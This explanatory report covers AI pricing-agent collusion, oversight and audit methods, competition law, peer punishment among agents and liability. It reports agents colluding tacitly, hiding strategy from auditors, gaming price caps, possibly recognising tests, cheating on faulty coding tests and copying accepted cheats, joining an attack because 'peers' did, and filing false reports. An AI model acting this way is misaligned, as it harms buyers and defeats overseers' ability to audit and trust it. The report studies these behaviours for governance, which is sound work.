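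The ban also conflicted with the rest of the agents' instructions, which told them to choose the quantities that would maximise their own firm's profit. A firm that can make nitrile gloves for $10 less than its rival has a good reason to make mostly nitrile gloves. Agents also had more to gain from breaking the ban, because dividing the glove market raises profit by 25% in every round, whereas breaking the rule in POLIS gained an agent little. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the gap.

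Written bans can work in markets where the agents have an obvious way to comply. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had two agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. GPT-5-mini agents with long-term goals charged 57% more than the competitive price. When instructed to avoid collusion, without being told how, they charged 29% less than the competitive price, which was close to the cost of production. The same model behaved worse under the ban in the Cournot market. An agent that wants to avoid collusion in a pricing game can lower its price, but it isn't obvious what it should do in a market with two products and unequal costs.

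That result came from only five runs, and it gives a competition authority little to rely on. A firm makes no profit if its agent prices at cost, so it has a strong incentive to leave the instruction out. Keppo and colleagues note that verifying what firms tell their agents currently seems impractical.

Ordinary business language in an agent's instructions may encourage collusion. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran a small Cournot test with Google's Gemini. Agents told to outperform and undercut their rival had only partly specialised by the fifth round. Agents whose instructions referred to efficient production instead had split the market completely after two rounds. Each version ran for just ten rounds, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that a firm can end up with a divided market without writing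 anything a lawyer would object to. Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose such instructions and to test several wordings before deploying a pricing agent.

### Logging, revision and veto

An overseer could also step in before each price takes effect. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) compared three forms of oversight in a simulated market with two sellers. The overseer logged the agent's price without interfering, asked the agent to revise it once, or vetoed it.

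The best oversight method depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded best to a request for revision, which took its prices below that level. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level whatever the overseer did.

The agents' private notes suggest that each model understood the rule differently. DeepSeek treated the overseer's price cap as a target to beat, GPT-5.4 mini set its prices just under the cap, and Claude wrote about the lower price as though it had discovered it in the market. The veto's effectiveness depends on where the cap is set, because an agent that prices just below it will overcharge by whatever margin the cap allows. Researchers can calculate the competitive price in a simulation, but a real authority would have to estimate it from costs that firms would rather keep private.

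Anto and Vazquez also examined what an auditor could learn from the agents' own accounts. Each agent kept private notes, publicly justified its price, and filled in a standard field to disclose its strategy. Some public justifications hid strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and in other cases even the notes didn't make the strategy clear. The standard field was the most informative of the three, but none of them reliably showed how an agent had interpreted the rule.

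In the toner experiment, violators nearly always mentioned the rule they were about to break, but an agent that colludes tacitly may have nothing so obvious to mention. In one of Keppo and colleagues' runs, an agent wrote about avoiding a price war 97 times in fewer than 350 rounds, but a manager at a firm that had never colluded might write the same thing. Accurate reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5's stated reasoning closely matched what drove its prices, but the prices were still above the competitive level.

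### Making collusion harder to sustain

If auditors can't rely on what agents write, an authority can try to change the conditions that let agents coordinate. Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers hinder coordination. Most of their agents ran on a fairly small open model from DeepSeek. Patient agents were instructed to maximise profit over a long period, while short-sighted ones aimed only for profit in the current round. They averaged each result over ten runs.

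| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| One language model and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
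| Five patient agents | 3% |

As in the glove example, patience matters because an agent that gives no weight to later losses will take the extra $200 today. One such agent is enough to undermine the arrangement.

An agent that couldn't see its rival's prices couldn't tell when the rival was inviting it to charge more. In one run, it held its price at $1.60 while its better-informed rival tried $1.65, got no response and eventually settled at $1.55. When both agents could see each other's prices, they settled at about $1.80.

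Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Using models from different companies also seems to make little difference. In the Cournot experiment, mixed pairs with no rule had an average grade of 3.2 and identical pairs 3.0.

The paper's title overstates how fragile collusion is. With GPT-5-mini, prices were still 36% above the competitive level when only one agent was patient, and 42% above it when only one could see the other's prices, compared with 57% without these differences. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, and collusion disappeared only with five.

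An authority can't easily order firms to be less patient, but it can restrict the data they share. That is a problem for the enforcement system in the Cournot market, which depended on public figures for every firm's output. The figures that let a program detect a divided market also let each firm check that its rival is keeping to its side. An authority could avoid this problem by requiring firms to report detailed figures to it in confidence and publishing only delayed totals.

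Idowu and colleagues recommend giving AI agents delayed or combined data and using sealed bids, which prevent agents from responding to each other's offers. They cite a case in which the European Commission suspected container shipping companies of signalling price rises through public announcements. The Commission made the companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices but didn't fine them.

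One survey sorts the tools used against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. Developers can build sanctions directly into the training of agents that learn by trial and error. In one simulation the survey describes, researchers penalised an agent whenever its price rose above the market average, and collusion almost disappeared once the penalty was large enough. It is hard to decide whom to punish when nobody planned the collusion. Governance includes denying the team that tunes a pricing agent access to the thresholds that would flag it for collusion.

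Leniency is the hardest of the five to apply to agents. Under programmes for human cartels, the first firm to confess escapes punishment. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel of European truck makers. But a firm whose agent has drifted into high prices may have nothing to confess and no documents to hand over.

Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that does not require a confession. An authority promises to top up the revenue of the first firm to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. In the glove market, the first firm could start selling latex gloves, knowing that the authority would make up the $356 a round it stood to lose. The threat of retaliation would no longer keep the market divided. If every firm expects this, prices fall at once and the authority never has to pay. However, the authority must first be confident that the firms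 are colluding, or it may subsidise an ordinary price war. Firms might also take turns colluding and claiming the money.

### What competition law covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US federal law, still requires an agreement. It prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Most cases about algorithms concern rivals that use the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), customers of Las Vegas hotels complained that the hotels had all licensed software that recommended room rates. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case because separate decisions to buy the same product didn't amount to an agreement.

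In July 2026, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed a similar case about the same software to proceed, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* Customers alleged that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fed their private prices and occupancy figures into the software, which combined them to produce its recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, the hotels allegedly accepted about 90% of the recommended rates, and rates rose in parallel even as occupancy fell. The hotels could override a recommendation, but the complaint said the system scored them on how often they did. The court stressed that pricing algorithms aren't unlawful in themselves, and it hasn't yet decided whether the allegations are true.

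Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* explains that the Atlantic City case differs from the Las Vegas case mainly because the Las Vegas hotels' customers had not alleged the pooling of private data.

The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, also targets shared data. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* describes the settlement of November 2025, in which RealPage admitted no liability. RealPage may not market software that uses competitors' sensitive data if the data is less than a year old or relates to active leases, and a court-appointed monitor supervises the company. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* reports that a proposed judgment against the landlord Willow Bridge would go further, barring even Willow Bridge's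 own software from using private data from another of its properties. Keppo and colleagues' result on missing data supports this approach, at least in a laboratory market.

The penalties could become harsher. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, warned that rivals could face prosecution if they shared a pricing tool on the understanding that it would use their private data to set one another's prices.

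Several states have passed their own laws. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also makes lawsuits easier to start. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint has to show that a conspiracy is plausible but doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently. New York's law covers only rents but is broader in other ways. It applies to public as well as private data, requires no proof of harm to competition, and can hold landlords and software providers liable if they acted with reckless disregard (Baker McKenzie, 2025). New Jersey enacted a law on rent-setting algorithms in the summer of 2026.

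None of the federal cases covers the situation in the glove market, where each firm has its own agent, the agents see only public figures, and nobody has agreed to anything. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* criticises California's law for targeting only explicit collusion through shared tools. In the Cournot experiment, the program fined firms for the structure of the market, without proof of an agreement. An American authority would probably need new legislation to do the same. There is a good argument against granting that power in full, since the program would also have fined a firm that specialised in nitrile gloves because it was better at making them.

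A flag could instead trigger an investigation of the agent itself. Investigators can't put a sales manager back into last year's market to see what would have happened if a rival had cut its price. They can do something close to this with an AI agent, by running it in a simulated market, lowering the rival's price and watching whether it retaliates. Idowu and colleagues include such replays among their suggestions for audits, and a replay would test for the reaction that defines collusion in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*

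Chen, Hansen and Lu propose in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that agents undergo tests of this kind before firms deploy them. In their pricing game, GPT-4o was instructed not to undermine profits, and its prices drifted up to the monopoly level and sometimes beyond it. They trained another version to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. That version resisted stable collusion, and its prices moved towards the competitive level when they encouraged it to explore. Under their proposal, accredited testers would examine agents through controlled access, so that developers could keep their code secret. If a certified agent later caused harm, courts would presume that its developer hadn't been negligent unless someone showed otherwise.

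An agent might recognise the test and compete only during it. Chen and colleagues propose varying the payoffs and wording at random, and treating software that detects the test as the law treats devices that cheat on car-emissions tests. They would also require a new test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. A few words about efficiency in the instructions may be enough to lead agents to divide a market, so a glove maker that rewrote its agent's instructions every week would need a test every week. To limit the cost, an authority could reserve full tests for markets with only a few sellers, where collusion is easiest to sustain.

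## Whether AI agents punish other agents that break rules

A competition authority can test only a few pricing agents, but agents that share a market or a code base see one another's actions all the time. If they punished rule-breakers themselves, the authority would need far fewer inspectors. People often enforce rules this way, for example when colleagues stop helping someone who never helps anyone else. AI agents can also punish rule-breakers, but whether they do depends heavily on the model and its instructions. They also copy one another's violations.

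### The public goods game and the price of punishing

Economists study this kind of enforcement with the public goods game, in which group members decide how much to put into a shared pot. Suppose four agents each receive 20 tokens. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token an agent puts in returns 0.4 tokens to every member, including itself. Each agent ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one agent contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, it ends up with 44 and they each get 24. An agent that cares only about its own tokens does best by keeping them (free-riding), whatever the others do.

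Many versions of the game add a stage of costly punishment, in which a player can spend a token to take three from someone else. The free rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing, so another player can cancel that gain by spending four. If the free rider contributes in the next round, each of the others earns 8 tokens more than before. The agent that paid for the punishment gains 4 tokens overall, while the two that did nothing gain 8 each. Each of the three would therefore prefer that another did the punishing, and if they all wait, the free rider continues to withhold its contribution. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, call this a second-order dilemma.

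People do punish each other, and they cooperate more when they can. In the human data that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* uses as a benchmark, players with the same payoffs contributed an average of 3.0 tokens in the last of ten rounds when they couldn't punish, and 15.2 when they could. Peer sanctions also reduce the amount people take from a shared resource by 30% to 60%, according to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people chose in every round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but about 93% had joined it by the end.

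In some societies, human free riders spend their tokens on punishing the people who contributed most, apparently in revenge for being punished themselves.

### Agents that can choose sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the 2006 experiment with language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, choosing a group each time. Each copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and another 20 for sanctions. Each token used to punish took three tokens from the target, and each token used to reward gave the target one.

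| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 93% by the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
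| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Three of the five chose the group without sanctions more than half the time, and all five contributed less than any of the conventional models. One of them, o1-mini, wrote in its reasons that contributing nothing would earn it the most when nobody could punish it. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the group with sanctions, so reasoning doesn't consistently lead a model to avoid them.

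Agents could also join that group without punishing anyone. GPT-4o hardly ever punished, and it earned more per round than any other model. The agents that punished most, relative to rewarding, did badly. With o3-mini at high effort, agents contributed enough for each to earn more than 47 tokens a round, including the 20 for sanctions. Each earned 37, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably accounts for the difference, since each token spent on it removes four from the group. However, this was a single run, and all these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

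*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested Qwen 2.5 models small enough to run on a researcher's own computer. The models contributed slightly less when they could punish. Mainly the mid-sized models punished high contributors, and two did so even in the first round, when they could not have been retaliating. The largest model punished low contributors, as an enforcer should.

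Unlike people, the Qwen agents didn't take revenge. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the amount it handed out in the next. Calling the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" made no consistent difference. The program recorded any answer it couldn't read as zero, so the agents may have tried to punish more often than the figures show.

### Punishing on behalf of strangers

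Players who punish others in a public goods game can hope to recover the money they spend doing it. In third-party punishment, an observer pays to punish someone who has wronged a stranger. That is closer to what a regulator would want from a purchasing agent that notices forced labour in someone else's order.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents running on four models with 1,017 people. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could wipe out the first player's earnings by giving up a set number of points, from 0 to 9 depending on the trial. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as they had to give up more points. The models punished more often than people did. They were usually quick to punish even a 16–14 split, and their punishment hardly increased as splits became more unequal. They also gave less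 weight to the points they would lose, although the reasoning models came closer to people. GPT-3.5 even punished more when it had to give up more points.

An agent that punishes without weighing the cost might spend $900 investigating a $10 overcharge. An operator could give it a budget, but the wording of its instructions also affects how much it punishes. Agents punished more when Liu and colleagues asked them to rate their emotions before deciding. The same request also made people punish more, but the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people.

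In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents watched a player keep all $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. 64.8% of agents punished the player when they knew a future partner would hear about their decision, compared with 48.9% when it would stay private. When the decision was public, partners later entrusted 22% more money to agents that had punished than to those that had not, provided the researchers had prompted the partners to consider whom they were dealing with.

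These agents had invented backgrounds and personalities. Agents without invented backgrounds and personalities always punished. The 16-point gap therefore shows that being observed can affect whether agents punish, but the percentages depend on the characters the researchers wrote.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents could also agree on rules about punishment beforehand. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had groups of six agents write their own rules in three settings: a public goods game, a trading market, and a grid where teams gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, each agent could propose two changes, and the group adopted any change that won a majority. In 30 runs, no group proposed that agents pay to punish one another.

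Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. But 29 of the 30 groups did adopt penalties, such as a 5% cut in an agent's share of resources. They assigned enforcement to a central administration, which fits the second-order dilemma (each member would rather leave punishment to others) better than a dislike of sanctions. The simulation had no such administration, so the penalties depended on agents choosing to obey. The result also has a narrow scope, because only the public goods game gave agents an explicit way to pay to punish.

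The researchers also ran an automated search for rules that would make a group productive. For the public goods game, the search produced instructions to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a scale that combined wealth and survival and subtracted conflict. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.38, and groups with no rules scored 0.34.

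The conflict measure, which counts tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every public goods run. This casts doubt on Niranjani and colleagues' view that punishment explains much of the advantage. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the agents may simply have obeyed the instruction to contribute. They kept obeying it when the researchers changed the game so that each contributed token returned only 0.75 tokens to the group. Contributing then reduced the group's total wealth, and the groups with the imposed rules did worst of the three. The groups that wrote their own rules could see the new payoffs and did best.

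### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents that work together can also teach each other to break rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic label marked code that passed the tests as accepted and everything else as rejected.

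Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty. In a later experiment with the same sentence, the cheating rate was 44% when no accepted cheat was visible and 96% when one was. The sentence therefore caused some of the cheating that, judging by the headline figures, seems to come from seeing teammates cheat.

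Rejecting cheats did not reliably deter other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author.

This seems at odds with the toner experiment, in which news of a fine at another office made some models far more compliant. One possible reason is that Penny, the purchasing agent, already knew how to buy from a certified supplier, whereas honest programmers had no way to pass the faulty test. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and gives them a method that works. If the cheat is rejected, they no longer have permission, but they can still see the method. Deleting rejected code from the shared record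 might therefore reduce cheating more than labelling it, though Vaid didn't test this.

Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a separate experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Sending a warning takes almost no effort, so it largely avoids the second-order dilemma. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

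Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The habit didn't always last, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem. In a smaller experiment that kept each agent in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Handing the work to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes reduced the 70% rate to 39%. An operator that finds a cheat should therefore restart the agents that saw it as well as the one responsible.

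Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. But copying has contributed to at least one real incident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the reasoning of an agent that took part in July's attack on Hugging Face. The agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". Redwood Research suspects that training agents to help other agents teaches them to go along with peers even when those peers misbehave.

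### Why the results conflict

GPT-4o almost never punished in the public goods experiment. In the other experiment, when the researchers gave it no personality, it always punished the player who kept the $10. In the public goods experiment, it could reward others or do nothing while the group still prospered, whereas in the other it could only choose whether to punish one plainly selfish player.

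Differences between models are just as large, as in the results for Llama and o1-mini. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat led 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents to cheat, but only 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 agents never cheated.

Operators can also get agents to punish by instructing them to. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) simulated diners who split the bill equally and could order a cheap or an expensive meal. The researchers told some agents to be "moralists", who punish greedy diners and anyone who fails to punish them. Punishment then sustained cooperation, as a well-known mathematical model predicts. Because these agents were told to punish, the result is little evidence about whether agents would do so spontaneously.

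The stakes are artificial in all these games, since an agent can't spend its tokens on anything. For an agent at work, the closest equivalent to tokens is the time and computing power it needs for its own task. A purchasing agent told to find gloves quickly has no reason to spend ten minutes investigating another hospital's order unless its instructions make that part of the job. It may also have no tool for imposing a penalty.

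A percentage from a token game is therefore a poor guide to how often a hospital's agent would punish. Games are more useful for showing that a design can fail, or which changes to the conditions alter behaviour. They may also help people choose models. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* uses a set of games, including one with peer sanctions, to predict how well teams of models do scientific work. Vaid's results probably transfer better than most, at least to programming, because the agents did real coding with ordinary tools.

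### Peers or a designated enforcer

Leaving punishment to peers can produce too much of it as well as too little. In the four-player game, spending four tokens was enough to cancel the free rider's gain. If the other three agents each spend four without coordinating, they spend 12 in total and the free rider loses 36, three times what it gained. A designated enforcer would spend four tokens once, which a levy of one token per agent would cover.

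Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared several arrangements in the same simulated market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents produced and swapped three goods, and either side of a swap could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers added programmed cheats after rounds 50, 100 and 150, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. These are the honest agents' average gains over 200 rounds under five of the arrangements:

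| Arrangement | Gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| A neutral program completes the swap if both sides ask it to | 1,556 |
| A central program warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Agents can talk, but nobody enforces anything | 1,209 |
| Victims pay a fee to complain to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

Peer punishment came last, 43% below no enforcement. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because a group that never punished anyone should have done about as well as the group with no enforcement. The agents with peer punishment were already 41% behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. They may have wasted resources on punishing each other. Each arrangement had only one run, so the central program's small advantage over no enforcement could be luck. The neutral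 program did best because it prevented cheating instead of punishing it, as the guard on a payment does.

One of the agents can also be the designated enforcer. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played a public goods game and one acted as manager, with the power to punish and reward the others. The share of Grok 3 agents that contributed anything rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. But the groups with a manager could also send messages, and the groups without one couldn't. In a separate test, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%, so the manager probably added little.

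The experiment with mixed groups is a fairer test because all the groups could communicate. With an elected manager, 99% to 100% of agents contributed. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Alibaba's Qwen Plus, the most persistent free rider, and half a point lower in the mix that didn't. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. Peers seem able to persuade one free rider to contribute by example and conversation, but they seem to need an enforcer when there are more.

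The manager's power also caused problems. When the job came with a salary, five of the six models offered private deals to win or keep it, compared with two when it was unpaid. Voters provided little supervision, as groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections and mixed groups did so only 8.3% of the time. Hiding punishers' identities would protect them from revenge, but most models broke more promises about what they would contribute when punishment was anonymous.

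Peers also make poor judges when they have something to gain. Agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations filed false reports to remove competitors. Ng and Shen found a subtler tactic when they replaced the programmed cheats with AI saboteurs. The most effective saboteurs cited a real trade and invented a motive for it, for example by claiming that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents could verify the trade but not the motive. Together with many bogus offers, these messages cut trade among honest agents by 28.5% over 50 rounds. A designated enforcer is easier to shield from gossip, but if it misunderstands a rule, it makes the same mistake in every case, as Robodebt did.

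It makes sense to separate reporting violations from punishing them. Peers are well placed to notice violations and warn others, which takes little effort, while a program with published penalties can check the evidence and impose the sanction. Nobody can bribe the program by offering it votes, and a person can review its decisions. Group decisions can work when the remedy is simple, as when the agents in the fishery voted to return an offender's catch, but they are harder to defend when agents disagree about what happened.

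### Reporting violations to people

Separating the jobs works only if agents report what they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which a teammate's cheat had already been accepted. This is encouraging, but the instructions had told agents to stop and explain, so it was following a procedure rather than deciding on its own to report a teammate. According to Vaid, the honest minority of Google DeepMind's mathematical agents reported the cheating to the other agents but had no way to stop it from spreading.

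The attack on Hugging Face is less reassuring, because the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop it. The foundation suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the shared message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents there may have been the least likely to object. Redwood Research thinks some may have found the board by accident. If so, their silence is more worrying, because agents with no plan to cheat saw the attack and apparently told nobody.

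Few people would object to an agent telling its own principal that another agent has broken a rule, but people disagree about reports to outsiders, especially when the principal is the one breaking the rule. Suppose a hospital's agent discovers that the hospital knowingly buys gloves made with forced labour. The hospital saves $9,000 on each order, so it may ignore an internal report. The workers abroad have no other witness, and an agent that said nothing would help to hide a serious crime.

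However, the agent may be wrong. It sees invoices and messages, but not the conversation in which a lawyer cleared the supplier. If it had the error rates assumed earlier for the health authority's monitor, it would falsely accuse someone in 82% of its reports. Thousands of copies of one model could make the same false accusation in the same week, and a competitor could provoke one by planting a forged document where the agent would read it. Hospitals would also stop giving agents access to sensitive records if the agents might send them to strangers, so the agents would detect fewer violations.

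These objections are strong enough that an agent shouldn't contact outsiders on its own initiative, at least while its judgement is this unreliable. It can still refuse to place the order and record why. To keep the hospital from suppressing the report, the agent's software could send a copy to a person outside the purchasing department, such as a compliance officer, and store another in a log that the hospital can't edit. An inspector could then read the report without the agent having to decide whom to trust.

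## Legal responsibility and public supervision

An inspector who reads the agent's record of the glove order still has to decide who should answer for the order. The agent can't, because it has no money and, as Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* points out, no legal personality. In 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot by arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. The tribunal held the airline responsible, according to Collard's *AI acts like an employee* (2026).

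A person or company has to pay when an agent causes harm. Who pays also largely determines who will spend money on monitoring, since few firms pay to prevent losses that fall on somebody else.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for any harm its agent causes, however careful that party was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

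Suppose a purchasing company runs an agent that orders supplies for clinics, and each wrong order costs a clinic $20,000 in cancelled operations. The company can choose between three levels of monitoring:

| Monitoring | Yearly cost | Wrong orders | Harm to clinics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Automated checks | $30,000 | 4 | $80,000 | $110,000 |
| Automated checks and human review | $90,000 | 2 | $40,000 | $130,000 |

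Automated checks have the lowest total cost. Under strict liability the company bears that total, so it chooses them. If courts applying a negligence rule expect only automated checks, the company pays $30,000 with them and $200,000 with no monitoring, so it makes the same choice. However, the clinics then bear the remaining $80,000 of harm instead of the company.

That difference can decide whether the company uses an agent. If the agent earns it $70,000 a year before these costs, the company makes $40,000 under negligence and keeps using it, although the clinics lose $80,000. Under strict liability, the company would lose $40,000 and go back to human buyers. But strict liability can also stop a useful agent. If the same agent saved the clinics $100,000 that the company couldn't charge them for, everyone together would be $60,000 better off with it, but the company would still shut it down.

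Negligence also requires a court to know what good monitoring looks like. Suppose the company could pay someone $10,000 to approve every order without reading much, and this prevented one wrong order in ten. (Anthropic's human testers refused about one dangerous command in seven.) If a court accepted any human approval as sufficient care, the company would save $20,000 by replacing its automated checks with this person, and the clinics would lose $180,000. Under strict liability, the company would have no reason to do this because it would cost the company $190,000.

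This is a good reason to prefer strict liability while nobody agrees on how to supervise an agent properly. But strict liability still depends on whether victims can trace the harm. Automated checks cost $30,000 and prevent $120,000 of harm, so the company will keep them only if at least a quarter of that harm would lead to successful claims. If the clinics can't show which company's agent placed a bad order, strict liability won't protect them either.

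### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Several parties could be liable for the same order: the user who gave the instruction, the deployer that runs the agent, the developer that trained the model, and the platform where the agent shops or pays. Economists usually recommend putting the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and which party that is depends on what went wrong.

Suppose 10,000 companies use agents built on one model, and instructions hidden on websites trick each company's agent into wasting $500 a year, or $5 million in total. The developer should bear this loss because it could prevent most of it with $1 million of extra training, while the companies would spend $3 million in total if each bought its own filter for $300.

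The deployer is better placed than the developer to prevent purchases from unapproved suppliers, because the developer has never seen the hospital's list. The deployer could connect the payment system to the list for perhaps $1,000. Having a user spend a minute approving each of 200 orders a month would cost $2,400 a year, and the user would still miss some unapproved purchases. The marketplace is in the best position to stop a seller from impersonating an approved supplier, since it can verify each seller once on behalf of every buyer.

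Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, similarly expect developers to be better placed than downstream companies to stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data, because otherwise each of those companies would have to build overlapping safeguards. But developers can't foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools and uses it.

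Payments companies and banks have not agreed on how to divide liability. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six large banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September 2026 of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" in purchases by agents. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports their proposal that liability should reflect the point where risks and errors enter. Merchants have good reason to like this, since they worry about refunding purchases that went wrong for reasons outside their control. However, an error isn't always cheapest to stop where it enters. For example, hidden instructions may enter through the website of a small shop that doesn't know they are there.

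The parties can also move the cost among themselves by contract. A purchasing company that is liable to clinics can insist that the developer reimburse it for faults in the model. This works if the two have similar bargaining power, but Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience of software providers pushing risk onto users who had little control over it. SCL's *When AI Acts* notes that such contracts don't bind regulators, so a business can agree with its supplier about who bears a risk and still be liable to them.

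The user is usually the worst choice to bear the loss from an agent's mistake. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) warns that a consumer who taps "yes" on a wrong order may find it harder to argue that someone else was at fault. If that tap shifted the whole loss to the consumer, the company behind the agent could escape liability by adding approval requests, even though people catch few errors when reviewing them.

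### Owners who cannot pay

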